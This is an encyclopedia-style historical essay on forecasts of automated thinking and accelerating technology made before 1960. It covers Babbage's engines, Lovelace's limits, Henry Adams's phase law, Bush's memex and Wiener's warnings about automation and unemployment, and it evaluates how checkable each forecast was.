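# Forecasts of accelerating technology and automated thinking made before 1960

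## What was predicted, and on what machines

Forecasts of accelerating technology and automated thinking are older than the electronic computer. Charles Babbage was designing engines to replace human calculators in the 1820s. By 1960, the people who built and first used electronic computers had predicted machines that would converse, translate, play chess, prove theorems and design better machines. Some of them gave dates, while others named things they said no machine would ever do.

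Nine people recur in this history:

- Charles Babbage, a Cambridge mathematician, planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed.
- Ada Lovelace, a mathematician and Babbage's associate, wrote the fullest early account of that engine.
- Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, developed the differential analyser, a mechanical device for solving equations, and directed American military research in the Second World War.
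- Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.
- Alan Turing, an English mathematician, worked out the theory of a universal computing machine in 1936 and later programmed the computers at Manchester.
- John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician at Princeton, set out the plan of the modern computer with his collaborators in 1945.
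- Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist in Pittsburgh, came to computers through the study of how people in organisations make decisions.
- Allen Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, worked with Simon on early programs that searched for proofs by rules of thumb.
- I. J. Good, a British statistician and a wartime codebreaking colleague of Turing's, argued that a machine able to design better machines would start a rapid chain of improvement.

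### Acceleration, automation and limits

An acceleration claim is a statement that the rate of technical change is itself rising. Machines whose speed doubles every five years do not meet this definition, because their percentage growth rate is constant, even though each period adds more speed than the last. They would meet it if the doubling time fell from five years to three and then to two. People may call both patterns "acceleration", but the two produce very different results over a few decades. The best-known acceleration claim is a remark, attributed to von Neumann by a friend, about technology approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

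An automation claim is a prediction that a machine running without step-by-step human control will take over a particular task from people. Maurice Wilkes, who designed the EDSAC computer at Cambridge, made a modest one in a BBC radio talk in June 1951. He told listeners that some parts of programming seem to call for human intelligence but "can really be done according to a set of rules". *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the talk from the BBC's transcripts.

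A limit claim says that machines cannot do some task, or cannot exceed some speed or size. Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything". In 1950, Turing addressed this sentence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* as one of the standing objections to thinking machines. He had met so many limit claims that he gave a general form for them, in which the speaker grants everything achieved so far but says that no one will ever make a machine do X. His examples of X include telling right from wrong and enjoying strawberries and cream.

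One statement can belong to more than one kind. Good starts from an automation claim (machines will take over the design of machines) and derives an acceleration claim from it. It helps to keep the claims separate because a critic may accept the first and still doubt the second.

### What makes a forecast checkable

To check a forecast, a reader needs a defined event, a date, the conditions the forecast depends on, and the probability the forecaster gave it. Most early statements lack at least one of these.

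The predicted event has to be something that two people who disagree about machines could both recognise. In 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at Manchester, said he would not grant that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Anyone can inspect a sonnet, but Jefferson gave no test for whether thoughts and emotions had led the machine to write it.

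If a forecast has no date, the forecaster can always say that the event is still to come. By contrast, a single working machine can refute a limit claim, which says that machines will never do something, but no amount of waiting can confirm it.

Conditions matter because a forecast may depend on money, computer memory or staff that never arrive, in which case it lapses without testing the reasoning behind it. The stated probability matters because a failure counts more heavily against a forecaster who was nearly certain than against one who was guessing. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A failed forecast therefore receives a penalty of 0.81 at 90 per cent confidence and 0.36 at 60 per cent.

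Wilkes closed his 1951 talk by saying that he did not doubt that the future would bring "important and exciting developments", a prediction with no specific event or date. Turing's forecast of machine conversation, published the year before, includes an event, a rough date and a condition about memory, but indicates his confidence only with the words "I believe". Turing thought conjectures were worth making because they suggest useful lines of research, and that they do no harm as long as the writer keeps them apart from proved facts. That is a reasonable standard for a working scientist, though someone planning around a forecast would need more from it.

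### Human computers and ENIAC

For about three centuries, the word "computer" referred to a person. Light (1999), in *When Computers Were Women*, gives its original meaning as "one who computes" and cites research that finds the word in the seventeenth century, when it described men who tracked the course of time in their calendars. Turing still used the older sense in 1950, when he explained the digital computer as a machine meant to carry out anything a human computer could do. He described a human computer as someone who follows a book of fixed rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail".

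The largest American need for human computers in the Second World War came from artillery. Gunners used firing tables, and each table required many calculated trajectories. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory in Maryland recruited about two hundred women to do the calculations. One of the women, Kathleen McNulty, described the work in a recollection that Light reprints. She calculated the shell's position at every tenth of a second from the muzzle to the ground, using an equation with about fifteen multiplications and a square root. Near the speed of sound, where a shell wobbles, she might cut the interval to a hundredth of a second. Every four lines she checked the figures by Simpson's rule, a standard formula for approximating the area under a curve. Even at tenth-of-a-second intervals, a 60-second flight required 600 positions and about 9,000 multiplications.

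The women had mathematical training, most of them at college level, yet the Army graded the job as subprofessional. A 1942 memorandum from the American aeronautics research committee reported that engineers felt "mere repetitive calculation" wasted their education. So employers were already separating routine mental work from work that needed judgement before anyone had an electronic machine to do the routine work.

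ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, was the Army's attempt to speed up the tables. The University of Pennsylvania began building it under a contract of June 1943 and dedicated it in February 1946, after the war. According to Weik's *The ENIAC Story* (1961), a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to compute a 60-second trajectory, Bush's differential analyser needed 15 minutes, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. Estimates of the desk time vary. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts it at 12 hours, and Light reports anything from twenty minutes to several days, depending on the method. ENIAC was 2,400 times as fast as a person at a desk by Weik's figures, and 1,440 times as fast by the university's.

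ENIAC had about 19,000 vacuum tubes and could add two numbers in a fifth of a millisecond, so arithmetic was no longer the slow part. Its operators set up each problem by hand, with switches and cables, and Weik records that setting up and checking a new problem took weeks. Six of the women who had computed trajectories became its programmers. Its working memory held only twenty ten-digit decimal numbers. In early 1948, at von Neumann's suggestion, the Army's laboratory left the cables fixed and put coded instructions on banks of switches that had previously held tables of numbers, which made it faster to change problems.

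### The stored-program computer

A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist who had used ENIAC, explained this to BBC listeners in May 1951. As Jones quotes him, most recent machines had one store for both, and only an entry's use, not its form, showed whether it was a number or an instruction.

In Turing's example, each position in the store has a four-digit address. The instruction "add the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and put the result back in 4302" could be written as 6809430217, where the first eight digits are the two addresses and the final 17 selects the operation. The control unit reads instructions in the order they are stored and has each one carried out, unless an instruction changes that order. An instruction may send control back to an earlier position, either always or only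 if a certain position holds zero. A programmer can therefore write a short group of instructions once and have the machine repeat it until some condition holds.

Max Newman, the mathematician who started the Manchester computer project, thought the machines' power lay in carrying out many operations from few written instructions. If 100,000 operations needed 100,000 written instructions, he said in a BBC talk, the person punching the tape might as well do the sums. He also warned against reading too much into words like "obeys". A machine obeys an instruction, he said, as a train obeys the points, going to Crewe or Macclesfield depending on how they are set. But because instructions are stored as numbers, a program can alter its own instructions by doing arithmetic on them as it runs. Newman thought there was some justice in calling this an ability to learn from results.

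Haigh, Priestley and Rope note in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* that practically everyone treats the arrival of the stored program in the late 1940s as the main dividing line in the history of computers, but that confusion about what the term covers is widespread. They trace the approach to von Neumann and his collaborators in 1945.

The first such machine to work was the small Manchester "Baby", which on 21 June 1948 ran a program by Tom Kilburn that found the highest factor of a number. Kilburn and Frederic Williams had built it to test a memory that held binary digits as spots of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube. The charge leaked away in about a second, so the circuits had to read and rewrite each spot continually. The main memory held 32 rows of 32 bits. Within days, the Baby found the highest factor of 2 to the power 18 in 52 minutes, using about 2.1 million instructions,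 according to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Small Scale Experimental Machine*. An operator could change the program by resetting part of the memory from a keyboard, whereas rearranging ENIAC for a new job could take days.

Larger machines followed quickly. Wilkes had EDSAC running at Cambridge in May 1949, and that year the Manchester group enlarged the Baby into the Manchester Mark 1, adding a multiplier and a magnetic drum as a second, slower store. The Mark 1 ran for nine hours without error one night in June 1949, according to the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Mark 1*. The engineering firm Ferranti turned the design into a product and delivered its first Mark 1 to the university in February 1951.

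The important property of these machines for forecasters was their generality. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage and a suitable program can imitate any other machine that moves between distinct states, so, speed aside, nobody needs to design a new machine for each new kind of computing. A prediction that computers would do some mental task could therefore be about memory, speed and programming, without assuming a new kind of machine.

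### The size and speed of the Manchester machine

Turing measured memory by what he called storage capacity, the logarithm to base 2 of the number of different states a machine can be in. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6, since 2 to the power 1.6 is roughly 3. A store of *n* binary digits has 2 to the power *n* states and therefore a capacity of *n*, so the unit of capacity is the bit. Because the measure is a logarithm, the capacity of two machines joined together is the sum of their separate capacities.

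For the Manchester computer Turing counted 64 magnetic tracks of 2,560 bits, eight electronic tubes of 1,280 bits, and about 300 bits elsewhere:

64 × 2,560 + 8 × 1,280 + 300 = 174,380 bits

That is about 22 kilobytes. Elsewhere in the passage he uses a rounder figure of 165,000, which is close to the 163,840 bits of the drum alone. He calculates that a hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty decimal digits, would hold about as much as three such machines.

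He published the count in 1950 and wrote of a machine "now working", but the figures fit the Ferranti computer that arrived a few months later. Williams and Kilburn (1951) report that the last experimental machine held only 5,120 bits on its tubes and 40,960 on its drum. They report that the Ferranti machine held 10,240 bits across eight tubes and 150,000 on a drum that could be extended to about 600,000.

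The Ferranti machine took 1.2 milliseconds to select, interpret and carry out an addition, or about 830 additions a second, and 2.16 milliseconds for a multiplication. Most instructions that did no arithmetic took 0.96 milliseconds, according to *Systems Architecture of the Ferranti Mark I* (Our Computer Heritage, 2024). Its additions took about six times as long as ENIAC's, but the Manchester store was roughly 260 times as large as ENIAC's memory, which held twenty numbers, or some 660 bits, not counting what its operators set on switches.

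The equipment was still large and delicate. The main unit filled two bays, each 17 feet long and 9 feet high, and the university lined the walls of the room with wire mesh in case the city's trams disturbed the charges on the tubes. In June 1951 Wilkes told his radio audience that one could count the electronic digital computers in operation on the fingers of one hand, and that nobody had yet programmed one to play bridge.

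## Mental labour and laws of acceleration before the computer, 1820s to 1930s

The American army had about two hundred people calculating firing tables, organised in a way that was by then about 150 years old. The best-known early case is from revolutionary France, where the engineer Gaspard de Prony took charge in 1791 of a government project to produce new logarithmic and trigonometric tables for the decimal units France was adopting. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so astronomers, navigators and surveyors relied on tables of them.

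De Prony soon worked out that even with three or four skilled helpers he would not live to finish the tables. He recalls in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables* that he came across Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a bookseller's shop and opened it at the chapter on the division of labour, where Smith describes a pin factory. He decided "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

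He divided the staff into three tiers. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Below them, seven or eight people with a good knowledge of mathematics turned the formulas into starting numbers and checked the finished work. The remaining sixty to eighty only added and subtracted. According to Babbage's *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), nine-tenths of this lowest tier knew no other arithmetic, and they usually made fewer mistakes than those who did. The historian Lorraine Daston reports that they did about 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, in duplicate to catch errors. According to her *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* (2017), the tables filled seventeen folio volumes, but the French never published them in full and few people ever used them.

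### Why addition was enough

The lowest tier needed only addition and subtraction because of the method of differences. Babbage tested his first model of a calculating engine with the formula x² + x + 41, which gives 41, 43, 47 and 53 for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The gaps between these values are 2, 4 and 6, growing by 2 each time. Anyone who starts with the first value (41), the first gap (2) and the amount by which the gaps grow (2) can continue the table by addition, without knowing the formula.

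| x | Value | First difference (gap to the next value) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

To make a new row without squaring anything, the worker adds the previous row's first difference to its value, then adds 2 to that difference. For x = 5, the value is 61 + 10 = 71 and the first difference is 10 + 2 = 12.

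The method works for any polynomial, meaning a sum of whole-number powers of x with constant multipliers, because each round of differences lowers the highest power by one. Here the difference between one value and the next is 2x + 2, and the difference between successive values of that expression is always 2. A polynomial whose highest power is x³ takes three rounds to reach a constant, and one whose highest power is x⁵ takes five.

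Over a short stretch of the table, a polynomial approximates logarithms closely enough. Babbage explained in an 1822 letter to Humphry Davy, the president of the Royal Society, that de Prony's middle tier calculated fresh differences every two hundred entries and the lowest tier filled in the entries between. The main table used five orders of differences, so each new logarithm took five additions. The numbers from 10,000 to 200,000 therefore required about 950,000 additions, not counting the duplicate set.

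An early mistake spoils every later entry in the stretch. Babbage saw that this made checking easy: if the last number on a page matched a value calculated separately, the whole page must be right. (Strictly, two mistakes could cancel out, but that would be rare.)

### Babbage's case for an engine

In his letter, Babbage proposed a machine to do the adding. The middle tier would give its starting numbers to the engine instead of to the lowest tier. Because the mathematicians had already published their formulas, one or two people could do their part. Babbage calculated that the staff would fall from 96 to 12. His upper figures for the three tiers add up to 94, not 96, but the difference barely affects the saving.

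He already had a small working model, limited to formulas with a constant second difference. A friend writing down its results kept ahead of it at first, but once the numbers reached four digits the machine was at least as fast as he was. In one trial it produced 44 digits a minute. At that rate, the machine would have needed about 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous running, to produce the roughly eight million digits in de Prony's main table.

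Ten years later Babbage generalised the argument in a chapter called *On the Division of Mental Labour*. He claimed that dividing mental labour, his term for thinking done as paid work, saved as much time as dividing manual work. In the previous chapter, he had calculated the saving in a pin factory where wages ran from fourpence-halfpenny to six shillings a day. If the best-paid man made whole pins by himself, even if he worked just as fast, they would cost three and three-quarter times as much, because he would spend most of his day on work that a much lower-paid worker could do. Babbage argued that having a mathematician add up columns of figures wastes money in the same way.

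Babbage's chapter on mental labour also moves from using cheap workers to replacing them. He wrote that the lowest tier's work "may almost be termed mechanical", and that a finished calculating engine would replace all of it. To show that wheels could add, he asked readers to picture three clocks, A, B and C, each with one hand, set to 1, 3 and 2. Each stroke of C moves B's hand forward by one division, and each stroke of B does the same to A's. If someone rings A, B and C in turn, over and over, A strikes the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on.

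The wage argument for a machine is weaker than it looks. Babbage himself noted that labour of this sort "can always be purchased at an easy rate", so an engine that replaced it would have to be cheap too. Accuracy was a better argument. A friend of his had found more than five hundred errors in one set of French astronomical tables, most of them made in printing, and Babbage designed his engine to set its own type.

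The 1832 passage forecasts a clear event, the replacement of the people who did the adding, but gives no date. Babbage never finished the engine. The Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard completed a machine of the same type in 1853, though nobody mass-produced it. Daston finds that the British Nautical Almanac, one of the heaviest users of calculation, started using calculating machines only around 1930.

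### Lovelace on what the engine could do

By the 1840s Babbage had moved on to the Analytical Engine. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, described it in French in 1842, and Lovelace published an English translation the following year with long notes of her own. *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* begins with a division close to de Prony's, between the part of mathematics that follows fixed laws that moving matter can express and the part that needs reasoning.

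In *Notes by the Translator*, Lovelace explained that the earlier Difference Engine could only add. Each of its seven columns of discs passed a number to the next, and a mathematician had to reduce any other operation to a series of additions. The Analytical Engine would add, subtract, multiply and divide directly. Punched cards, borrowed from the Jacquard loom that wove patterned silk, would set the order of the operations. Since the cards held operations, not data, one set would work for every case of a formula.

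This separation led her to a larger prediction. She defined an operation as "any process which alters the mutual relation of two or more things", and the things need not be numbers. If someone could express the relations between musical notes in a suitable form, she wrote, the engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She gave no date, but programmers have met her condition many times since the 1950s by writing rules of harmony into programs that compose.

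Her final note, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints from the 1843 text, begins with a warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. Then comes her most quoted sentence:

"The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything."

Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Turing left out the word "whatever" when he quoted this sentence in 1950, and replied that machines often took him by surprise. In her next lines, extracted on Libarynth's online reference page *The Analytical Engine*, Lovelace specifies that the engine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", and that it can follow analysis but cannot anticipate "any analytical relations or truths".

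Read with those lines, the sentence rules out an engine that sets its own problems or finds a truth without being given a procedure for finding it. It still allows results that nobody knew beforehand, since Lovelace says in the earlier notes that no one need have worked through the operations before the engine does. She also expected the engine to influence science indirectly, because people would see a subject differently once they had rearranged its formulas for the machine.

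Lovelace was also writing about one design, and she limited it to what people know how to order it to do, which can change. If someone worked out how to write instructions for learning from experience, the engine could, by her own account, carry them out, and people would then disagree about whether the results were original. Her remark describes the Analytical Engine accurately, but it does not prove that no machine will ever originate anything.

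*Lovelace and Babbage and the creation of the 1843 notes* records that nobody built the engine at full scale. In 1888, Babbage's son Henry told the British Association in *The Analytical Engine* that he was still "well assured that a time will come" for the engine's completion, but he gave no date.

### How calculation lost its prestige

Daston's main argument is that people came to see calculation as mechanical work before machines did much of it. De Prony called his workers' methods "purely mechanical", though they used only pen and paper. He noticed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence, who led "an automatic existence, so to speak". On Daston's reading, once people regarded the human adders as mindless, it was natural for Babbage to think that a mindless machine could replace them.

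She also traces the reputation of people with a gift for mental arithmetic. Around 1800, people saw such a gift as an early sign of mathematical genius, as it had been in Carl Friedrich Gauss. By the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet was testing two calculating prodigies in his Paris laboratory, and one of them lost to a department-store cashier at multiplying small numbers. Binet concluded that their real gifts were memory and attention. Insurance offices had been using calculating machines since the 1870s, so this evidence is less useful for the claim about timing. It fits better with the idea that mental arithmetic lost prestige while the machines were in use than with the idea that it had already lost it before they arrived.

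Babbage expected that a few superintendents would look after the engine and that the middle tier would have less to do. This was not quite what happened when machines arrived. In 1928 the head of the Nautical Almanac office wanted to rent a punched-card machine to calculate the positions of the Moon. Daston gives the cost as £607, against £500 a year by the old methods, and the staff would have had to punch twelve million digits onto three hundred thousand cards. A few years later, preparing work for the machines and their operators took up 20 to 30 per cent of the calculation. The new methods were eventually at least 20 per cent cheaper, partly because the office could hire young women at low wages to run the machines.

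Simon Schaffer's *Babbage's Intelligence* (1994) examines Babbage's long quarrel with Joseph Clement, the engineer he employed to build his engines. Schaffer argues that talk of an intelligent machine credited its designer and hid the skill of the people who made it. David Alan Grier's *When Computers Were Human* is about the people who worked as computers, and treats calculation as a trade with its own history. Both works make it harder to read Babbage's word "mechanical" as a neutral description of a task, since it also described the worker's rank and pay.

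### Butler's letter of 1863

Babbage and Lovelace predicted what particular machines would do. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, was more interested in how fast machines in general were improving. In June 1863 he sent *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed Cellarius, to the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*. He begins with his generation's pride in its mechanical improvements, which he says he means to humble. He traces machinery back to the lever, then contrasts the "gigantic strides" from there to the steamship *Great Eastern* with the slow progress of animals and plants.

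Samuel Butler wrote that machines were "gaining ground on us every day" and would eventually enslave their makers. He reused the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* (Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*). Butler compared the speeds of machine and human progress, but he did not measure either speed or claim that the faster one was increasing, both of which Henry Adams tried to do.

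### Henry Adams and the square root of history

Adams was an American historian and a grandson of President John Quincy Adams. He dated his essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (Adams, 1919). Adams took his model from chemistry, where a substance such as water changes from ice to liquid to steam at definite critical points. He proposed treating human thought as a substance that changes phase in the same way, with attraction in place of pressure and acceleration in place of temperature.

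His evidence for acceleration was that the force at society's command, by horsepower or any other scientific measure, was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800. It had, he said, "doubled ten times over". Spread evenly over the century, that is one doubling every ten years, or growth of about 7 per cent a year. The essay gives no figures for shorter periods that would show the doubling time falling.

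He looked instead for a physical law that fit. He first tried gravity, using the comet of 1843 as it fell towards the Sun, but found that the comet gained speed far too slowly to match society. He then turned to what he called the electric law of squares, and assumed that the average motion of each phase is the square of the motion in the phase before. He reasoned that if thought speeds up by squares, each phase should last only the square root of the previous phase's length.

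Adams needed one phase of known length to start from. He chose the Mechanical Phase, which he dated from Galileo, Bacon and Descartes in about 1600 to the discovery of radium in about 1900. The rest is arithmetic:

- The Religious Phase before 1600 lasted 300² = 90,000 years.
- The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- The Electric Phase would last √300, or about 17.5 years by his rounding, to 1917.
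- The Ethereal Phase would last √17.5, or about 4 years, and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Adams knew that his date of 1900 for the end of the Mechanical Phase was open to dispute. If the phase ran for another hundred years, it would last 400 years in total, the next two phases would last 20 and about 4.5 years, and the sequence would end in about 2025. He called the difference to the last term negligible. The last phase does grow by only a few months, but its end date moves by more than a century.

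He also mentioned a case for ending the Mechanical Phase in about 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but he did not work it through. The phase would then have lasted 270 years and the next two about 16.4 and 4.1 years, so thought would have reached its limit in 1890, nineteen years before he finished the essay. The forecast depends almost entirely on when the historian decides the last long phase ended.

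The end date also depends on the number of phases. Adams stopped at the Ethereal Phase, but his list of physical phases continues past ether to space and "hyper-space". Two more square roots give phases of about 2 years and 1.4 years, which move the end to 1925. Repeated square roots of 300 get closer and closer to 1, so an endless list would keep adding phases of slightly more than a year and give no final date. By contrast, when growth becomes infinite at a finite date, the remaining steps shrink fast enough to add up to a limited time.

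The choice of units is a more serious fault. A length of time does not have a square root that is also a length of time. Adams could take the root of 300 only because he was counting in years, and the same 300 years give a different answer in any other unit:

| Unit | Mechanical Phase | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 3,600 | 60 (5 years) | 7.7 (8 months) | 1905 |
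| Years | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| Decades | 30 | 5.5 (55 years) | 2.3 (23 years) | 1978 |
| Centuries | 3 | 1.7 (173 years) | 1.3 (132 years) | 2204 |

Using centuries as the unit also changes the past. The Religious Phase would have lasted 3² = 9 centuries and begun in AD 700, which would leave out the Greeks, the Romans and the first seven hundred years of Christianity. A rule based on ratios would avoid the problem. If each phase lasted a tenth as long as the one before, the dates would be the same whether calculated in months or centuries. But Adams would then have had to justify the ratio from evidence, and he couldn't calculate it from only one phase of agreed length.

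He did not claim much for the result. He wrote that the historian might guess "merely for the amusement of guessing", and he left it to physicists to correct the values. He also allowed for two opposite outcomes. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of forces "on a cosmic scale". Both 1921 and 2025 have passed, but he defined the event so loosely that there is little to check. Physicists soon gave up the ether, after which he had named the last phase, and they worked out quantum mechanics within a few years of 1921, when thought was supposed to reach its limit.

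### Ogburn and the stock of inventions

William Ogburn, an American sociologist, proposed an explanation for acceleration that didn't rely on an analogy with physics. In *Social Change* (1922), he argued that inventors mostly combine things that already exist. The steamboat, for example, required both the steam engine and the boat. Since societies keep most of their useful inventions, the stock grows and later inventors have more to work with.

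Acceleration depends on how the number of new inventions each year grows with the stock of existing ones. If doubling the stock doubles the number of new inventions each year, the stock grows at a constant percentage, like money at compound interest. Growth could be faster if new inventions are combinations of existing ones. Ten inventions can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the stock more than quadruples the possible pairs. If inventors turned a fixed share of all pairs into new inventions each year, the percentage growth rate would keep rising.

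Most pairs of inventions are useless, however, and people have to search for the good ones. A thousand inventors cannot try four times as many combinations just because four times as many exist. Ogburn's mechanism gives a good reason to expect more new inventions from a larger stock of inventions, but whether growth speeds up, holds steady or slows down depends on how many people are searching and how long each search takes.

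## Bush and Wiener on the mechanisation of routine thought, 1945 to 1960

Ogburn thought that a growing stock of inventions gave inventors more to work with. Vannevar Bush, who had coordinated some six thousand American scientists during the war, argued that knowledge had outgrown people's ability to search it. *As We May Think* (Bush, 1945), published in the *Atlantic Monthly* that July, discussed what those scientists should do next. Bush complained that researchers could not find time to read each other's conclusions, much less remember them. The world had lost Mendel's laws of heredity for a generation, he wrote, because Mendel's paper did not reach the few people who could have used it.

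### Repetitive and creative thought

Bush's remedy depended on distinguishing creative thought from "essentially repetitive thought". He expected machines to give powerful help with repetitive thought, but wrote that "for mature thought there is no mechanical substitute". He counted as repetitive both adding a column of figures and any thinking that runs for a time "along an accepted groove". When people reason from facts by established rules, he thought, the creative part is choosing the facts and the rules, and a machine could do the rest. He thought a good mathematician had intuitive judgement about which manipulations to try, but might be quite bad at carrying them out.

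For repetitive thought, Bush expected electrical calculating machines that would follow instructions on a card or film and run at least 100 times as fast as the machines of 1945. He had some grounds for the figure, since physicists studying cosmic rays had already built circuits that counted 100,000 electrical pulses a second. ENIAC, which the army dedicated seven months after Bush's essay appeared, was far more than 100 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator.

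Bush also expected logic machines. An operator would put in a set of premises, turn a crank and get one valid conclusion after another. He thought machines that rearranged equations would take longer, because mathematicians would first have to replace their inconsistent symbols with a notation a machine could handle.

Bush gave an economic explanation for the failure of earlier calculating machines. Leibniz's took more labour to build than it could save, and Babbage's cost too much to construct and maintain. By 1945 factories were turning out working radio tubes by the hundred million for thirty cents each. Bush concluded that in an age of cheap, complex and reliable devices "something is bound to come of it".

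Searching through records was harder to mechanise. Card-sorting machines examined a few hundred cards a minute, and Bush expected photocells and microfilm to raise this to a thousand a second. At that rate, one of his examples, matching a set of fingerprints against five million on file, would take 83 minutes instead of about eleven and a half days (at 300 a minute). A telephone exchange is faster still because it does not examine every line. Each digit the caller dials rules out nine-tenths of the remaining lines, so six digits select one line from a million.

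Neither method helps people who do not know how a librarian has classified the fact they want. Bush noted that the mind works by association, and he proposed a desk called the memex that would hold its owner's whole library on microfilm. The owner could tap a key to join two related pages permanently, and could join many pages into a "trail". Bush imagined someone studying why the short Turkish bow beat the English longbow in the Crusades, linking an encyclopedia article to a history, then branching into textbooks on elasticity. A person would decide which links to make, and the memex would store and recall them. Bush also predicted a profession of "trail blazers" who would build trails for others.

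Bush gave no dates for his forecasts and deliberately kept to devices that engineers were already developing. Microfilm turned out to be the wrong medium, but his trails between documents resemble the links between web pages. His distinction between repetitive and creative thought is insecure because he defined repetitive thought by whether people have settled rules for it. If someone finds rules for choosing which facts to use, that choice becomes repetitive too. He also gave no test for "mature thought", so nobody can check his claim that machines cannot replace it.

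Bush did not expect the machines to put people out of work. He assumed that demand for calculation would grow along with the power to do it. He pictured "a whole roomful of girls" punching data for a single machine, and he thought there would always be plenty to compute in the affairs of millions of people.

### Wiener's second industrial revolution

Norbert Wiener did not think extra demand would protect the people in that room. His argument in *Cybernetics* (1948) started from what computers could be connected to. Computers of the time took in numbers and printed numbers, but they could also take readings from photocells and thermometers and use the results to drive motors. Gauges would then measure what the motors had done, so that the machine could correct itself.

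Feedback is older than electronics. When James Watt's steam engine ran too fast, two spinning balls swung upwards and moved a lever that reduced the steam. A computer with sensors and motors could apply the same principle to a whole assembly line. Wiener thought the arrival of the automatic factory depended only on people's willingness to put as much effort into it as they had put into radar during the war.

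Wiener then compared two industrial revolutions. The first had devalued the human arm, because a labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on wages low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the human brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Wiener thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second revolution, as some skilled carpenters and dressmakers had survived the first. But once it was complete, "the average human being of mediocre attainments or less" would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. By 1960, Simon was forecasting that machines would be able to do managers' work as well.

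Wiener compared machines with slaves to explain how human labour could become worthless, not just less valuable. He argued that mechanical labour has most of the economic properties of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slaves must accept the conditions of slaves. Workers can compete with a cheaper rival by accepting lower pay, but they still need enough to cover food and shelter. If a machine does the same task for less than that, they cannot keep the job at any wage they could live on.

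Wiener did not know whether losing menial work would be good for humanity, and he objected to judging the question by the money saved. He called for a society "based on human values other than buying or selling", which he said would take planning and struggle. He took his warning to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American unions. They listened sympathetically, but told him that union officials knew about shop-floor disputes and wages and were not ready for a question this large.

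### Ten to twenty years, or sooner in a war

*Cybernetics* gives no date for any of this. Wiener gave one in an August 1949 letter to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers (Wiener 1949). A large corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. On the technical side, he would recommend a small, cheap, fast computer, with instruments to feed it data and motors to carry out its instructions. He wrote that this would "undoubtedly lead to the factory without employees", and gave the car assembly line as an example.

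Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise "in some ten to twenty years", or between 1959 and 1969. If a war made it urgent to replace workers called into the armed forces, he thought large-scale industrial unemployment might follow within two years.

Wiener refused the corporation's request, but he expected other people to have the same ideas soon. He therefore offered to help Reuther's union either get into the business early and put the profits into an organisation for the benefit of labour, or try to suppress the technology altogether. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a forum post, quotes a history of his campaign which concludes that his approaches to the unions never led to the planning he wanted.

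Wiener also tried to reach the public. In 1949 Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of the *New York Times*, asked him to describe the "ultimate machine age". According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), Markel was dissatisfied with the draft and asked for another, which Wiener wrote but the newspaper never ran. The typescript, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), stayed in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology archives until a researcher found it in December 2012. Gizmodo's *The Lost 1949 Essay That Predicted The Computerized World We Live In* reports that the *Times* has since printed a long excerpt.

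In a passage that John Markoff of the *Times* quotes, Wiener predicted that the new machines could leave the routine factory worker "not worth hiring at any price". The worst result, "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty", would come from combining the machines with the way factories already valued people. He was therefore predicting what would happen under the existing industrial system, which he hoped people would change.

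Wiener gave his fullest forecast in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he again estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years "to come into their own". He expected a war with a major power such as Russia to fully establish the automatic age in less than five years. He based this on radar, which took about two years to become effective on the battlefield once the Second World War had made it urgent. The Korean War began in June 1950, but it was probably too small to meet his condition.

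Wiener expected demand for purely repetitive factory labour to stop abruptly. He thought the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke" and might ruin even the industries that had bought the machines. He partly blamed industrialists, who he thought would take a quick profit and get out before the crash.

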